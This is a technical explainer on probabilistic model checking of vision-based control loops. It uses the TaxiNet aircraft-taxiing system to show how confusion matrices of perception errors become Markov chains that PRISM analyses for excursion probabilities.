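# Probabilistic model checking of camera-based control loops

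## Background: camera loops, Markov chains and model checkers

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system is to do something specific, such as fail within the next minute. An engineer describes the system as a mathematical model in which events happen with given probabilities. A program called a model checker then computes this likelihood from the model. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the first algorithms to the 1980s, when the aim was to verify programs that make random choices. Engineers have since used the technique on airbags, pacemakers and satellites.

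A newer use of probabilistic model checking is on machines that steer by camera. A neural network, a program that has learnt its task from examples, estimates the vehicle's position from each image, and a controller steers accordingly. The network is sometimes wrong, and how often its errors end in an accident depends as much on the rest of the machine as on the network. One bad estimate may do no harm if the controller can correct the steering after the next image, but three in a row may send the vehicle off the road. The method described here replaces the camera and the network with a table of measured error rates, which makes the model small enough for a model checker.

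### The loop and TaxiNet

In a closed loop, the camera, perception network, controller and vehicle act on one another repeatedly. Each cycle begins with an image, which the perception network turns into an estimate of the vehicle's state, such as its distance from the middle of the road. The controller receives only this estimate, not the true state, and issues a steering command. The vehicle moves, and the camera takes the next image from the new position. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that such a loop behaves randomly even when the controller and the vehicle follow fixed rules, because the images vary.

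The running example is an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its perception network, TaxiNet, uses a picture from a camera on the aircraft to estimate two numbers: the cross-track error (cte), which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error (he), which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's heading and the centre line. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe a 24-layer network that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. On 11,108 images from their industrial partner, its estimates were off by an average of 1.185 metres for cte and 7.86 degrees for he.

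The same partner named two conditions for safe operation. The aircraft must never leave the taxiway, so its cross-track error must stay within 8 metres on either side. Its heading error must stay within 35 degrees, because the aircraft would be hard to manoeuvre from a sharper angle. The excursion probability is the probability that the aircraft breaks the 8-metre limit within a set number of steps.

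Writers on TaxiNet use "runway" and "taxiway" loosely. Watson and colleagues, for example, define the error in their taxiing study as excessive deviation from the "runway's centerline". The published property concerns the taxiway, the road aircraft use between runway and terminal, and takes its limits from taxiway dimensions.

Researchers have proved control loops safe for systems with a few simple sensor readings. But a colour image of TaxiNet's size consists of 216,000 numbers, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider such proofs intractable for inputs of this kind. A proof about the loop also has to establish which images can arise at a given position, and nobody has a formula for that. The view from two metres left of the centre line is different at noon, at dusk and in rain, and a camera can briefly malfunction.

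Watson and colleagues review several ways around the problem. Some researchers model the camera, either with explicit mathematics or with a second network trained to imitate it, and then verify the perception network against that model. This works only for networks of modest size, and realistic cameras are hard to model. Others write a contract, a condition that would keep the whole system safe if the perception network met it. If the network breaks the contract, the analysis doesn't measure how unsafe the system has become.

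A table of error rates avoids both difficulties. Its size depends on how finely the engineer divides up the aircraft's position and heading, not on the number of parameters in the network. However, the guarantee is weaker. Păsăreanu and colleagues call the result an average-case analysis. It applies to images like those in the test set and guarantees nothing about the worst image the camera might capture at an airport.

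### Markov chains and the probability of failure

This replacement produces a Markov chain. The chain has finitely many states, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a textbook chapter by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker with the same main title as their survey, gives a formal definition in which the chain has an initial state and a transition matrix P. The entry P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ in one step, so each row of the matrix adds up to one.

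A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose an aircraft is either centred, off-centre or in error (off the taxiway), and moves between these states as follows.

| From | to centred | to off-centre | to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| centred | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| off-centre | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| error | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row makes the error state absorbing, so an aircraft that enters it stays there. This modelling choice is useful because it makes the probability of being in the error state after three steps equal to the probability of having failed at any time during those steps. If the model let the aircraft return to the taxiway, an aircraft that failed at step two might no longer be counted as a failure at step three.

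The aircraft starts centred, which gives the distribution (1, 0, 0). Multiplying this row by the matrix gives the distribution after one step, (0.9, 0.1, 0). A second multiplication gives (0.87, 0.12, 0.01). The aircraft can fail within two steps only by moving off-centre and then out, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A third multiplication gives (0.855, 0.123, 0.022), so the aircraft fails within three steps with probability 0.022.

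Multiplying the matrix by itself first gives the result for every starting state at once. The last column of the matrix cubed contains 0.022 for a centred start and 0.145 for an off-centre start. If the aircraft is equally likely to begin in either state, the failure probability is their average, 0.0835. Watson and colleagues use this to compute failure probabilities for whole sets of starting distributions.

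A failure probability for a chain like this one means little without a stated number of steps. Both safe states can eventually lead to the error state, and no transition leads back out, so the aircraft fails with probability 1 over an unlimited number of steps.

### What PRISM takes in and returns

PRISM is a widely used model checker, and Storm is another. PRISM takes in two things, a model and one or more properties to check. The modeller writes the model as a list of commands, each with a condition and the possible changes that follow, with their probabilities. The invented aircraft needs three:

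```
dtmc
module aircraft
  s : [0..2] init 0;  // 0 centred, 1 off-centre, 2 error
  [] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=0) + 0.1:(s'=1);
  [] s=1 -> 0.6:(s'=0) + 0.3:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [] s=2 -> true;
endmodule
label "error" = s=2;
```

The first word stands for "discrete-time Markov chain", and `s'` denotes the value of `s` after the step. PRISM builds the states and the transition matrix from these lines.

For the basic query, `P=? [ F "error" ]`, PRISM computes the probability that the system eventually reaches an error state from the model's initial state. F stands for "eventually". For the aircraft above, this probability is 1, for the reason already given. Adding a step bound makes the query more informative. `P=? [ F<=3 "error" ]` returns 0.022, the probability of reaching an error state within three steps. An engineer with a fixed requirement can replace `=?` with a threshold, as the PRISM manual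 page *The P operator* explains. For example, `P<0.05 [ F<=3 "error" ]` returns true because 0.022 is below 0.05.

A step bound in PRISM counts transitions, and a model may need several transitions for one cycle of the loop. The TaxiNet model that Păsăreanu and colleagues print in the extended version of their paper uses five per cycle, for a check on the image, two estimates, a command and a movement. They therefore build the limit into the model with a counter that starts at 1 and stops the aircraft's movement when it reaches the horizon N, which allows N minus 1 control steps. This is why their query can use "eventually" and still return a probability below 1.

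PRISM can compute these answers from the matrix without simulating individual runs. It uses repeated multiplication for a bounded query and solves a system of linear equations for an unbounded one. A variant called statistical model checking does use simulation, and its answers are approximate. With the matrix method, any sampling error in the result comes from the transition probabilities that the modeller entered. For a camera loop, most of the uncertainty is in those probabilities, since they come from a finite set of images.

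### When the answer is a minimum and a maximum

A Markov chain leaves only chance unresolved, but often a choice is unresolved too. Suppose the designer of the invented aircraft has not yet decided how hard it should steer from the off-centre state. Gentle steering gives the row in the table. Sharp steering brings the aircraft back to the centre with probability 0.8 and sends it off the other side with probability 0.2. A model with such unresolved choices is a Markov decision process. A rule for making the choices is a strategy, and once a strategy is fixed, the model behaves like a Markov chain again.

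Different strategies give different failure probabilities, so PRISM offers two queries, `Pmin=?` and `Pmax=?`, for the lowest and the highest. Over three steps in the example, the minimum is 0.022, from always steering gently, and the maximum is 0.038, from always steering sharply. If the designer chooses the strategy, the minimum is attainable, and PRISM can produce the strategy that attains it. If the choice represents something outside the designer's control, such as gusts of wind, the maximum is the figure to plan for.

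A modeller who is unsure of a probability can give a range instead of a single number. Suppose the 0.1 in the off-centre row comes from a small sample, and the true value could lie anywhere between 0.05 and 0.15. The modeller can then replace 0.1 with `[0.05,0.15]`, a notation that the PRISM manual page *Uncertain Models* suggests for probabilities estimated from data. The probability of returning to the centre needs a matching range, 0.55 to 0.65, so that the row can still add up to one. With gentle steering only, the probability of failure within three steps now lies between 0.011 and 0.033.

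An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) allows both unresolved choices and ranges of probabilities. In PRISM, an IMDP query takes `min` or `max` twice, first for the strategy and then for the values within the ranges. `Pminmax=?` returns the lowest failure probability that a strategy can guarantee when the true probabilities are as unfavourable as the ranges permit. With both kinds of steering available and the range above applied to gentle steering, the result is 0.033, and gentle steering has a lower failure probability than sharp steering even at the unfavourable end of its range.

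### Where the method comes from

The step from image errors to a Markov chain goes back to *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021). Developers of perception networks routinely make a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network assigns images of each true class to each estimated class. Badithela and colleagues asked what such a table implies for the vehicle as a whole. They argued that "keep five metres away from obstacles" is easy to state and check, whereas nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

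Their example is a car on a road of 65 cells, with a stretch of sidewalk beside cell 57. If a pedestrian is on the sidewalk, the car must stop in cell 56; if the sidewalk is empty or holds some other object, the car must not stop there. At every step the perception component reports "pedestrian", "object" or "empty", and the controller acts on the report as if it were true. For each state s of the car and each possible report y, the algorithm looks up the state s′ to which the controller would take the car. It then adds C(y, x), the probability of reporting y when x is what is really on the sidewalk, to the transition probability P(s, s′). Storm then computes the probability that the car obeys the rules.

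One of the paper's cases shows that a control loop can succeed much less often than its perception component is correct. When a pedestrian is present, the component reports "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "object" with 2/15 and "empty" with 3/15. The car starts at 10 cells per step and can slow down by only one unit at a time, so it has to brake at all ten steps. Either "pedestrian" or "object" makes it brake at the first nine steps, but the last requires "pedestrian". The probability of stopping is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15. The paper gives this as about 0.895, but the decimal point is misplaced. The product is about 0.0895, so the car stops about one time in eleven, although the component is right two times in three.

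Badithela and colleagues use "confusion matrix" to mean a table of probabilities, with the true classes in the columns. The TaxiNet papers start from raw counts, with the true classes in the rows, and divide each row by its total to get the perception table. This table gives the probability of each estimate for each true cell. A cell is one of the finite ranges into which a quantity such as cross-track error is divided.

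In 2022 Radu Calinescu and colleagues used a method named DeepDECS to design controllers from confusion matrices. Păsăreanu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on DeepDECS, then took on the simpler task of analysing a fixed controller, using TaxiNet as their example, and presented the work at the 2023 Computer Aided Verification conference. In the car example, the pedestrian stays still, so the true class is the same for the whole run. TaxiNet has to estimate the aircraft's own position, which changes with every steering command. Each cycle may therefore use a different row of the perception table, and an error in one cycle affects which errors are likely in the next.

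## Dividing position and heading into cells and modelling the aircraft

A Markov chain needs a finite list of states, but an aircraft's position and heading vary continuously. The engineer therefore divides both into cells, then writes down which command the controller gives for each estimated cell and where the aircraft goes in response, none of which requires images.

### The grid

Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the 16 metres of taxiway into five cells, each 3.2 metres wide, and the 70 degrees of permitted heading into three cells of about 23 degrees.

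| Number | Cross-track error (cte) | Heading error (he) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.6 to 1.6 m (centre) | −11.67° to 11.66° (straight) |
| 1 | −4.8 to −1.6 m (left) | −35° to −11.67° (pointing left) |
| 2 | 1.6 to 4.8 m (right) | 11.66° to 35° (pointing right) |
| 3 | −8 to −4.8 m (far left) | none |
| 4 | 4.8 to 8 m (far right) | none |
| −1 | more than 8 m either way (error) | more than 35° either way (error) |

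From left to right across the taxiway, the position cells are numbered 3, 1, 0, 2 and 4. In a pair such as (1, 2), the first number is the position cell and the second is the heading cell, so the aircraft is left of centre and points right. There are 15 such pairs, plus the error states.

Only the true state can take the value −1. TaxiNet's outputs are scaled to stay within the limits, so they never indicate that the aircraft has left the taxiway, and the controller has no rule for that case.

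### The controller

The controller in the model looks up the estimated cells in a fixed table to choose one of three commands: straight, left or right. Păsăreanu and colleagues print the table as part of their PRISM code.

| Estimated position | Estimated heading straight (0) | Estimated heading left (1) | Estimated heading right (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| centre (0) | straight | right | left |
| left (1 or 3) | right | right | straight |
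| right (2 or 4) | left | straight | left |

An aircraft left of centre steers right until it points right, then holds that heading until it returns to the centre. The table gives the same commands for cells 1 and 3, and for cells 2 and 4, so some perception errors have no effect. If the network places a far-left aircraft in cell 1 instead of cell 3, the command stays the same, but placing it in cell 0 can change the command.

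### The movement rules

The 37 commands for the aircraft's movement in the PRISM code all follow one pattern. The steering command turns the heading by one cell, or leaves it unchanged if the command is "straight". The aircraft then moves one position cell sideways in the direction it now points, or stays in its cell if it now points straight. The next table gives the result for every true state and steering command.

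| True state (cte, he) | Straight | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | heading error | (0, 0) |
| (0, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | heading error |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (0, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | heading error | (1, 0) |
| (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | heading error |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (4, 2) |
| (2, 1) | (0, 1) | heading error | (2, 0) |
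| (2, 2) | (4, 2) | (2, 0) | heading error |
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | off taxiway | (1, 2) |
| (3, 1) | off taxiway | heading error | (3, 0) |
| (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (3, 0) | heading error |
| (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (2, 1) | off taxiway |
| (4, 1) | (2, 1) | heading error | (4, 0) |
| (4, 2) | off taxiway | (4, 0) | heading error |

Suppose the aircraft is 3 metres left of the centre line and points straight ahead, which is state (1, 0). The network estimates both cells correctly. The controller looks up "left, heading straight" and steers right. In the movement table, the row for (1, 0) and the column for "right" give (0, 2), so the aircraft is back in the centre cell but now points right.

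In the next cycle, the network estimates the position correctly but misreads the heading as straight. The controller looks up (0, 0) and commands "straight", whereas a correct estimate would have led to "left". The aircraft moves from its true state, (0, 2), to (2, 2), so it is now right of centre and still points right. The perception error enters the chain because the controller table uses estimates while the movement table uses true states.

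Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, first check the controller and the aircraft under perfect perception, which exposes faults not caused by the network. The two tables above pass this check. If every estimate is correct, the aircraft reaches (0, 0) from each of the 15 states within four steps, without reaching an error. This result was calculated by hand from the published rules and is not itself published. Every failure in this model therefore involves at least one perception error.

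### What the rules leave out

The rules contain no speed, and Păsăreanu and colleagues say that they ignore velocity for simplicity. The rules also give no duration for a step, and no single duration would fit the cell boundaries. In *SAVER* (2024), which describes a toolbox for checking neural networks by sampling, TaxiNet steers a Cessna at 5 metres per second. The model counts a sideways move of one cell width as one step, whether the aircraft points 35 degrees off the centre line and takes about 1.1 seconds at that speed, or points 11.67 degrees off and takes about 3.2 seconds. (These times, and the distances in the rest of this section, are calculated from the cell boundaries and are not published figures.)

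The model also omits drift within a cell. In the movement table, an aircraft in state (0, 0) that steers straight stays in (0, 0) for ever, even though heading cell 0 includes an aircraft that points 11 degrees to the right. At 5 metres per second, this aircraft drifts sideways by almost a metre every second, and from the centre line it would leave the taxiway after about 8 seconds.

A real controller would probably prevent this, because it can respond to small errors. The controller in *SAVER* sets the steering angle to −0.74 times the cross-track error minus 0.44 times the heading error. If the aircraft is on the centre line but points 11 degrees to one side, it steers about 4.8 degrees towards the other side. The discrete model leaves out both the drift and the correction, so it is hard to tell whether the omission raises or lowers the excursion probability.

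The same state and command always lead to the same next state, as if there were no wind and the steering always worked. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) keeps the movement table but adds chance to represent wind and faulty actuators. The aircraft carries out the chosen command with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05. An aircraft in (0, 0) that is told to steer straight can now end up in (1, 1) or (2, 2), even with perfect perception. The probability that it carries out ten commands in a row as issued is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so an engineer would need to measure the reliability of the steering before relying on the result.

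Every quantity added to the state multiplies the number of states. Dividing speed into four cells, for instance, would turn 15 states into 60. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes this growth as a practical limit of discrete models. It also says that assuming such a model represents the surroundings faithfully is unrealistic in most cases.

### Including every cell the aircraft could reach

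The movement table gives one next state for each state and command. A more cautious modeller can instead list every cell the real aircraft could reach.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for finding which cells the system can move to next. For each pair of a true cell and an estimated cell, it takes the corners of both, computes the command and resulting movement for each combination, and records the smallest and largest change. It then lists every cell that overlaps the resulting range. The paper applies the algorithm to a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, using a grid of 37 position cells by 29 velocity cells. Checking the corners is sufficient only if the extreme movements occur there, which may not be true when the controller is a neural network, as it is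 in this example.

To apply the same idea to the taxiing grid, suppose the aircraft travels 10 metres per step and holds its heading. In state (0, 0), it can start anywhere between −1.6 and 1.6 metres and point up to about 11.7 degrees either way, which moves it sideways by up to 2.0 metres. It therefore ends between −3.6 and 3.6 metres, so the single entry "stay in cell 0" becomes three possible position cells: 1, 0 and 2.

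The model doesn't specify how likely each of the three is. The modeller could estimate the probabilities, but they would depend on where in the cell the aircraft tends to be, which depends on its earlier movements. Leaving the choice open turns the Markov chain into a Markov decision process. `Pmax=?` then returns the excursion probability for the most harmful sequence of choices. If the modeller also enters the perception error rates as ranges, as Peper and colleagues do, the result is an interval Markov decision process (IMDP).

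*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), another survey, describes a different reason for having several next cells. With random disturbances, even the same starting point and command can lead to different cells. Probabilities, or lower and upper bounds on them, suit this case naturally because the variation comes from chance rather than from leaving the exact position within a cell out of the model.

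The cautious model can include physically impossible accidents because it discards the aircraft's exact position after every step. In the example, the aircraft can move from cell 0 to cell 2, which it enters at no more than 3.6 metres. The model then allows it to be anywhere up to 4.8 metres, so a second step can take it to cell 4 and a third can take it off the taxiway. A real aircraft that starts in cell 0 and drifts by at most 2.0 metres per step cannot get beyond 7.7 metres in three steps, so it cannot leave the taxiway in that time. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the same effect in a more general setting, where cautious bounds on movement add transitions that never occur in the sampled data.

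Whether the extra transitions make the analysis too imprecise depends largely on the size of the grid cells. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) models taxiing in this cautious way, with a second neural network in place of the camera. It shows that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere between the edges with a reasonably small heading error. For headings within 10 degrees, the set of reachable states shrinks to a small region near the centre in 16 seconds. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), two of three cautious methods fail to prove a taxiing system safe when the cells are made twice as high and wide. With cells 3.2 metres wide, a cautious model of TaxiNet would probably give an upper bound too high to be useful.

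The published rules are the better choice for a first analysis on a coarse grid, because they give one probability and a reader can check every transition by hand. Under these rules the aircraft and controller never fail by themselves, so any change in the result after retraining comes from the network. The rules therefore suit comparing two networks, and Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner was more interested in trends than in exact probabilities. But the rules cannot support an upper bound on the probability that the real aircraft leaves the taxiway. Such a bound needs the cautious model and error rates that hold throughout each cell. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that they assume such rates. In their model, the frequency of each estimate depends only on the cell and the lighting.

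### The unsafe set

The unsafe set contains the states that count as failure. In a model made of cells, its edge must fall on a cell boundary, so the engineer should set the limits before drawing the grid. The published grid ends at 8 metres and 35 degrees because those were the partner's limits.

Other studies of TaxiNet use much stricter limits. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement is that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. The nearest boundary in the published grid is at 1.6 metres. With that limit, a single wrong turn from (0, 0) would count as a failure, since it takes the aircraft to cell 1 or 2. The resulting probability would measure how well the system follows the line. The 8-metre limit is appropriate for measuring how often the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

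In the code of Păsăreanu and colleagues, a run ends at its first error, whether the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far. An aircraft that turns too far therefore never leaves the taxiway in the model, even if it would have done so a moment later. For example, an aircraft in state (3, 1) is at the far left and points left. If it steers further left, the model records only a heading error. The excursion probability leaves out all such runs. No run can end in both errors, so the two published probabilities sum to the probability of either. Watson and colleagues instead merge both errors into a single error state, so their figures are not directly comparable with the excursion probability.

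### The horizon

The horizon should match how long the system is in use. The published reason for a short horizon is that a separate planning layer sets waypoints along the taxiway, and the TaxiNet controller steers the aircraft only from one waypoint to the next. Scarbro and colleagues use horizons of 1 to 30 steps.

The rules do not give the step length needed to convert distance into steps, but the cell boundaries give a rough range. While moving 3.2 metres sideways, an aircraft travels 4.6 metres along the taxiway if its heading is 35 degrees off the taxiway's direction, and 15.5 metres if it is 11.67 degrees off. A 100-metre leg between waypoints would then take between 7 and 22 steps, which corresponds to N between 8 and 23. An engineer who cannot narrow this range should report the probability at both ends.

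The excursion probability is uninformative over a very short horizon. From (0, 0), the aircraft needs at least three steps to leave the taxiway, passing through cells 2 and 4 or 1 and 3, so the probability is zero for any N below 4, however bad the network is.

A taxi route usually has several legs. If the aircraft began each leg centred and straight, and had a 0.01 probability of leaving the taxiway on each, the probability of leaving it somewhere on a ten-leg route would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096. The published calculation starts from (0, 0), but the rules do not return the aircraft to the centre at each waypoint. A more careful calculation would start each leg from the distribution of states at the end of the previous leg.

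## Estimating error rates from labelled images

The controller table and the movement table determine what happens after each estimate. The Markov chain also needs the probability of each estimate, which the engineer obtains by running the network on images whose true cell is known.

### From counts to probabilities

Each entry α(s, s′) of the perception table is the probability that the network returns the estimated cell s′ for an image taken in the true cell s. An exact value would require every image the camera could ever take in that cell, so the engineer estimates it from a test set, by dividing a count in the confusion matrix C by the total of its row:

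α(s, s′) = C[s, s′] / Σₜ C[s, t], where t runs over all estimated cells.

Păsăreanu and colleagues do this calculation for TaxiNet's heading estimates, using the 11,108 images from Boeing. The next table gives their counts, with the resulting probabilities in brackets.

| True heading | Estimated straight (0) | Estimated left (1) | Estimated right (2) | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight (0) | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) | 7,035 |
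| left (1) | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) | 2,101 |
| right (2) | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) | 1,972 |

The first row sums to 4,748 + 2,139 + 148 = 7,035. When the aircraft is heading straight, the network therefore estimates its heading correctly with probability 4,748/7,035, or 0.675. It estimates "left" with probability 2,139/7,035, or 0.304, and "right" with probability 148/7,035, or 0.021.

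Each row of probabilities must add up to one, but the row in a worked example by Peper and colleagues adds up to only 0.36. They take four samples from one cell, with estimation errors of −1, 0, 0 and 1, and divide the count of each error by 11, the number of possible error values. This gives 0.09, 0.18 and 0.09. Dividing by the number of samples, four, gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their printed algorithm uses the correct total, so the mistake affects only the example.

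Dividing by column totals would answer a different question. When TaxiNet estimates "left", the aircraft really points left in only 2,010 of 4,360 cases, or 46%. That figure depends on the mix of headings in the test set: with twice as many left-heading images and the same error rates, it would rise to 63%. The row probabilities would stay the same. The chain needs the rows because it keeps track of the true state and has to generate an estimate from it. (The column figures, and the other figures below that combine published counts or tables, are calculations and not published results.)

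Anyone who copies a published confusion matrix should first check which axis shows the true values and which shows the network's estimates. The heading "Actual Label" refers to the network's estimate in the extended version of the TaxiNet paper, but "Actual" refers to the true cell in the conference version.

### Reading TaxiNet's two tables

Păsăreanu and colleagues report that TaxiNet places 62.39% of the images in the correct cross-track cell and 69.99% in the correct heading cell. The mean absolute errors are 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees, only about a third of a cell, but even a small error can change the cell if the aircraft is near a boundary. If positions were spread evenly across a cell 3.2 metres wide, an average error of 1.185 metres would move the estimate over a boundary in about 37% of cases, giving an accuracy of 63%. The same calculation for heading gives 66%. It ignores the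 uneven spread of the images and the limits on TaxiNet's outputs, so the close match for cross-track error may be partly luck, but it suggests that many of the images placed in the wrong cell have only small estimation errors.

However, near misses alone cannot explain the heading table. They should fall about equally on both sides, but the network mistakes a straight heading for "left" 14 times as often as for "right". It also estimates "left" for 4,360 images, more than twice the number taken with the aircraft pointing left. Păsăreanu and colleagues observe that the network performs better when the aircraft points left and suggest the position of the camera as a possible cause. A general bias towards "left" would produce the same pattern, because it would make the network look very accurate on left headings and less accurate on the other two. It would also push the aircraft to one side,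 because the controller steers right whenever the network mistakes a straight heading for "left" at the centre of the taxiway.

The cross-track table has five rows and five columns. The network is most accurate on the centre line, which Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute to training mainly on runs that followed the line. The two far cells have few images and poor accuracy. Error rates also differ between the left and right sides. An aircraft in this model can leave the taxiway only from a far cell, so the last step of every excursion depends on one of the two rows estimated from the fewest images.

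Păsăreanu and colleagues also say that the network makes no "blatant" errors, such as mistaking an aircraft left of the line for one on the right. They point to the zeros in the matrix, which show that no image from one side was placed in the far cell of the other. An estimate in the other side's near cell would be just as bad, though, because the controller gives the same command for that side's near and far cells. The network also confused left and right when estimating heading, giving "left" for 211 of the 1,972 images taken with the aircraft pointing right.

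The opposite error, reporting "right" for an aircraft pointing left, never occurred in 2,101 images. The formula therefore gives it a probability of zero, so the error can never occur in the chain. This problem falls under sampling error and confidence intervals.

### Why overall accuracy is not enough

Overall accuracy weights each row by its number of images. Since 7,035 of the 11,108 images show a straight heading, a network that always output "straight" would score 63.3%, not far below TaxiNet's 69.99%. That network would be useless for steering because its output would never indicate that the aircraft had turned.

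Accuracy also counts all errors equally, although some do not change the command. The next table combines the controller and movement tables for an aircraft that points right, assuming that the network at least correctly identifies whether the aircraft is left of centre, right of centre or in the centre cell.

| True position | Estimated right (0.516) | Estimated straight (0.377) | Estimated left (0.107) |
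|---|---|---|---|
| left (1) | moves to (0, 2) | heading error | heading error |
| centre (0) | moves to (0, 0) | moves to (2, 2) | heading error |
| right (2) | moves to (2, 0) | moves to (2, 0) | moves to (4, 2) |
| far right (4) | moves to (4, 0) | moves to (4, 0) | off taxiway |

On the right-hand side of the taxiway, mistaking "right" for "straight" does no harm, because the controller steers left in both cases. The network's heading estimate is correct only 51.6% of the time, but the command is correct 89.3% of the time. On the left-hand side, an aircraft pointing right is already heading back towards the centre and should hold its heading, but the same mistake makes the controller steer it further right, past the 35-degree limit. The probability of this happening in a single step is 0.484, counting both kinds of wrong estimate.

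Two networks can be equally accurate but differ in safety. Hypothetical networks A and B match TaxiNet except on the 955 right-heading images that TaxiNet gets wrong, where A always estimates "straight" and B always estimates "left". Both are correct on 7,775 of the 11,108 images, an accuracy of 69.99%. If the aircraft is in the far-right cell, pointing right, and its position is estimated correctly, it stays on the taxiway in the next step with network A but leaves it with probability 955/1,972, or 0.484, with network B.

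Precision and recall are more detailed scores than accuracy, but they have the same problem. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the perception component reports, and precision falls as the component raises more false alarms. In their 2021 study of a car and a pedestrian, Badithela and colleagues varied both scores. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when nobody was there. The car was required to do the first and avoid the second, so maximising either score could not satisfy all the requirements. An engineer can settle the trade-off only by putting each candidate table of error rates into the model of the whole loop.

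### What the images must satisfy

The true position and heading for each image must be measured independently of the network, and the measurement error must be small compared with the cell size. If an aircraft is 1.5 metres from the centre line but is recorded at 1.7, and a cell boundary lies between the two values, its image goes into the wrong row and a correct estimate counts as an error.

The test images should also be new to the network, since a network usually does better on images it was trained on. Păsăreanu and colleagues had no access to TaxiNet's training data, so they could not themselves compare it with the test images.

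Each true cell needs enough images of its own, which a large total does not guarantee. An aircraft that taxies well is rarely near the edge, so recordings of normal operation will contain few images from the far cells. The engineer has to collect these deliberately, by placing the aircraft off-centre or by using a simulator. In a second case study, on a simulated racing car that senses the track with a laser scanner, Watson and colleagues generated 1,000 test readings for every state in each type of track segment. They took the readings close to a standard position for each state, which suits an idealised car that moves from one grid point to the next. For a real vehicle, the same sampling would leave out positions near the cell boundaries, where a small error is most likely to put the estimate in the wrong cell, and would probably make the network look more accurate than it is.

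The hardest requirement is that the sample represent the images the aircraft's camera will capture in operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the distribution of images stays fixed over time and that the test images are independent draws from it. They do not say where or when the images were taken. Watson and colleagues later found that TaxiNet's errors differ sharply between bright and dark images, so the mix of lighting in the sample affects every probability in the table. The images would also not be independent if they came from video, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. A thousand such frames may contain little more information than a few dozen images taken on separate occasions.

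Having many more images from one cell than from another does not change the row probabilities, but the mix of positions within a cell can. For example, the far-right cell covers 4.8 to 8 metres. If most of its test images come from around 5 metres, its row mainly describes an aircraft that has just entered the cell.

Peper and colleagues check whether an old table still holds in a new environment. They collect labelled images there and, for each true cell, count how often each estimate occurs. They add one to each count, which amounts to treating all possible rows as equally likely at the start, and draw many rows of probabilities from the resulting Dirichlet distribution. Their confidence that the old table still describes that cell is the share of these rows whose probabilities all fall within the original model's ranges.

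They use the median confidence over all cells as the single figure for the whole system. They reject the minimum because a cell with only a few new images can have very low confidence even when the rest of the table fits well. The median separates old environments from new ones more reliably than the minimum, but it can stay high when the far cells fit badly or have hardly any data. Those cells matter most for an aircraft near the edge of a taxiway, so an engineer should report their confidence separately.

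A retrained network needs a new table of error rates. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their partner began retraining TaxiNet after seeing the confusion matrices. The same labelled images can be reused if they are kept out of the training. The grid, controller table and movement table do not change.

### Outputs that differ from the state

So far the rows and columns have referred to the same cells, but Watson and colleagues let the columns be any outputs the network can produce. They write the table as α(s)(y), where s is a true state and y is an output, and again divide each count C(s, y) by its row total. The table no longer has to be square, but the Markov chain follows from it in the same way.

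This helps when the sensor cannot measure the whole state. The racing car's state includes the number of steps it has spent in the current track segment, which a single laser reading does not contain. It can also make a table smaller. The taxiing controller treats near and far cells on the same side alike, so three columns (left, centre and right) are enough for cross-track error. The table still needs all five rows, because the aircraft's next position depends on its true cell. Merging the columns leaves every transition probability in the chain unchanged.

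One table could also cover both TaxiNet's position and heading estimates, with 15 rows for the true pairs and 15 columns for the estimated pairs. Păsăreanu and colleagues use two tables for simplicity, which treats the position and heading errors as independent. A joint table avoids that assumption but spreads the same 11,108 images over 15 rows, an average of about 740 each.

### Error rates that depend on distance

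As a car approaches a pedestrian, the detector's error rate changes. A single confusion matrix pools results for pedestrians 5 metres away with results for pedestrians 90 metres away. In *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) instead use one matrix for each distance band. At each step, the algorithm takes its probabilities from the matrix for the object's band. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (2022), explains that detection works better for nearer objects.

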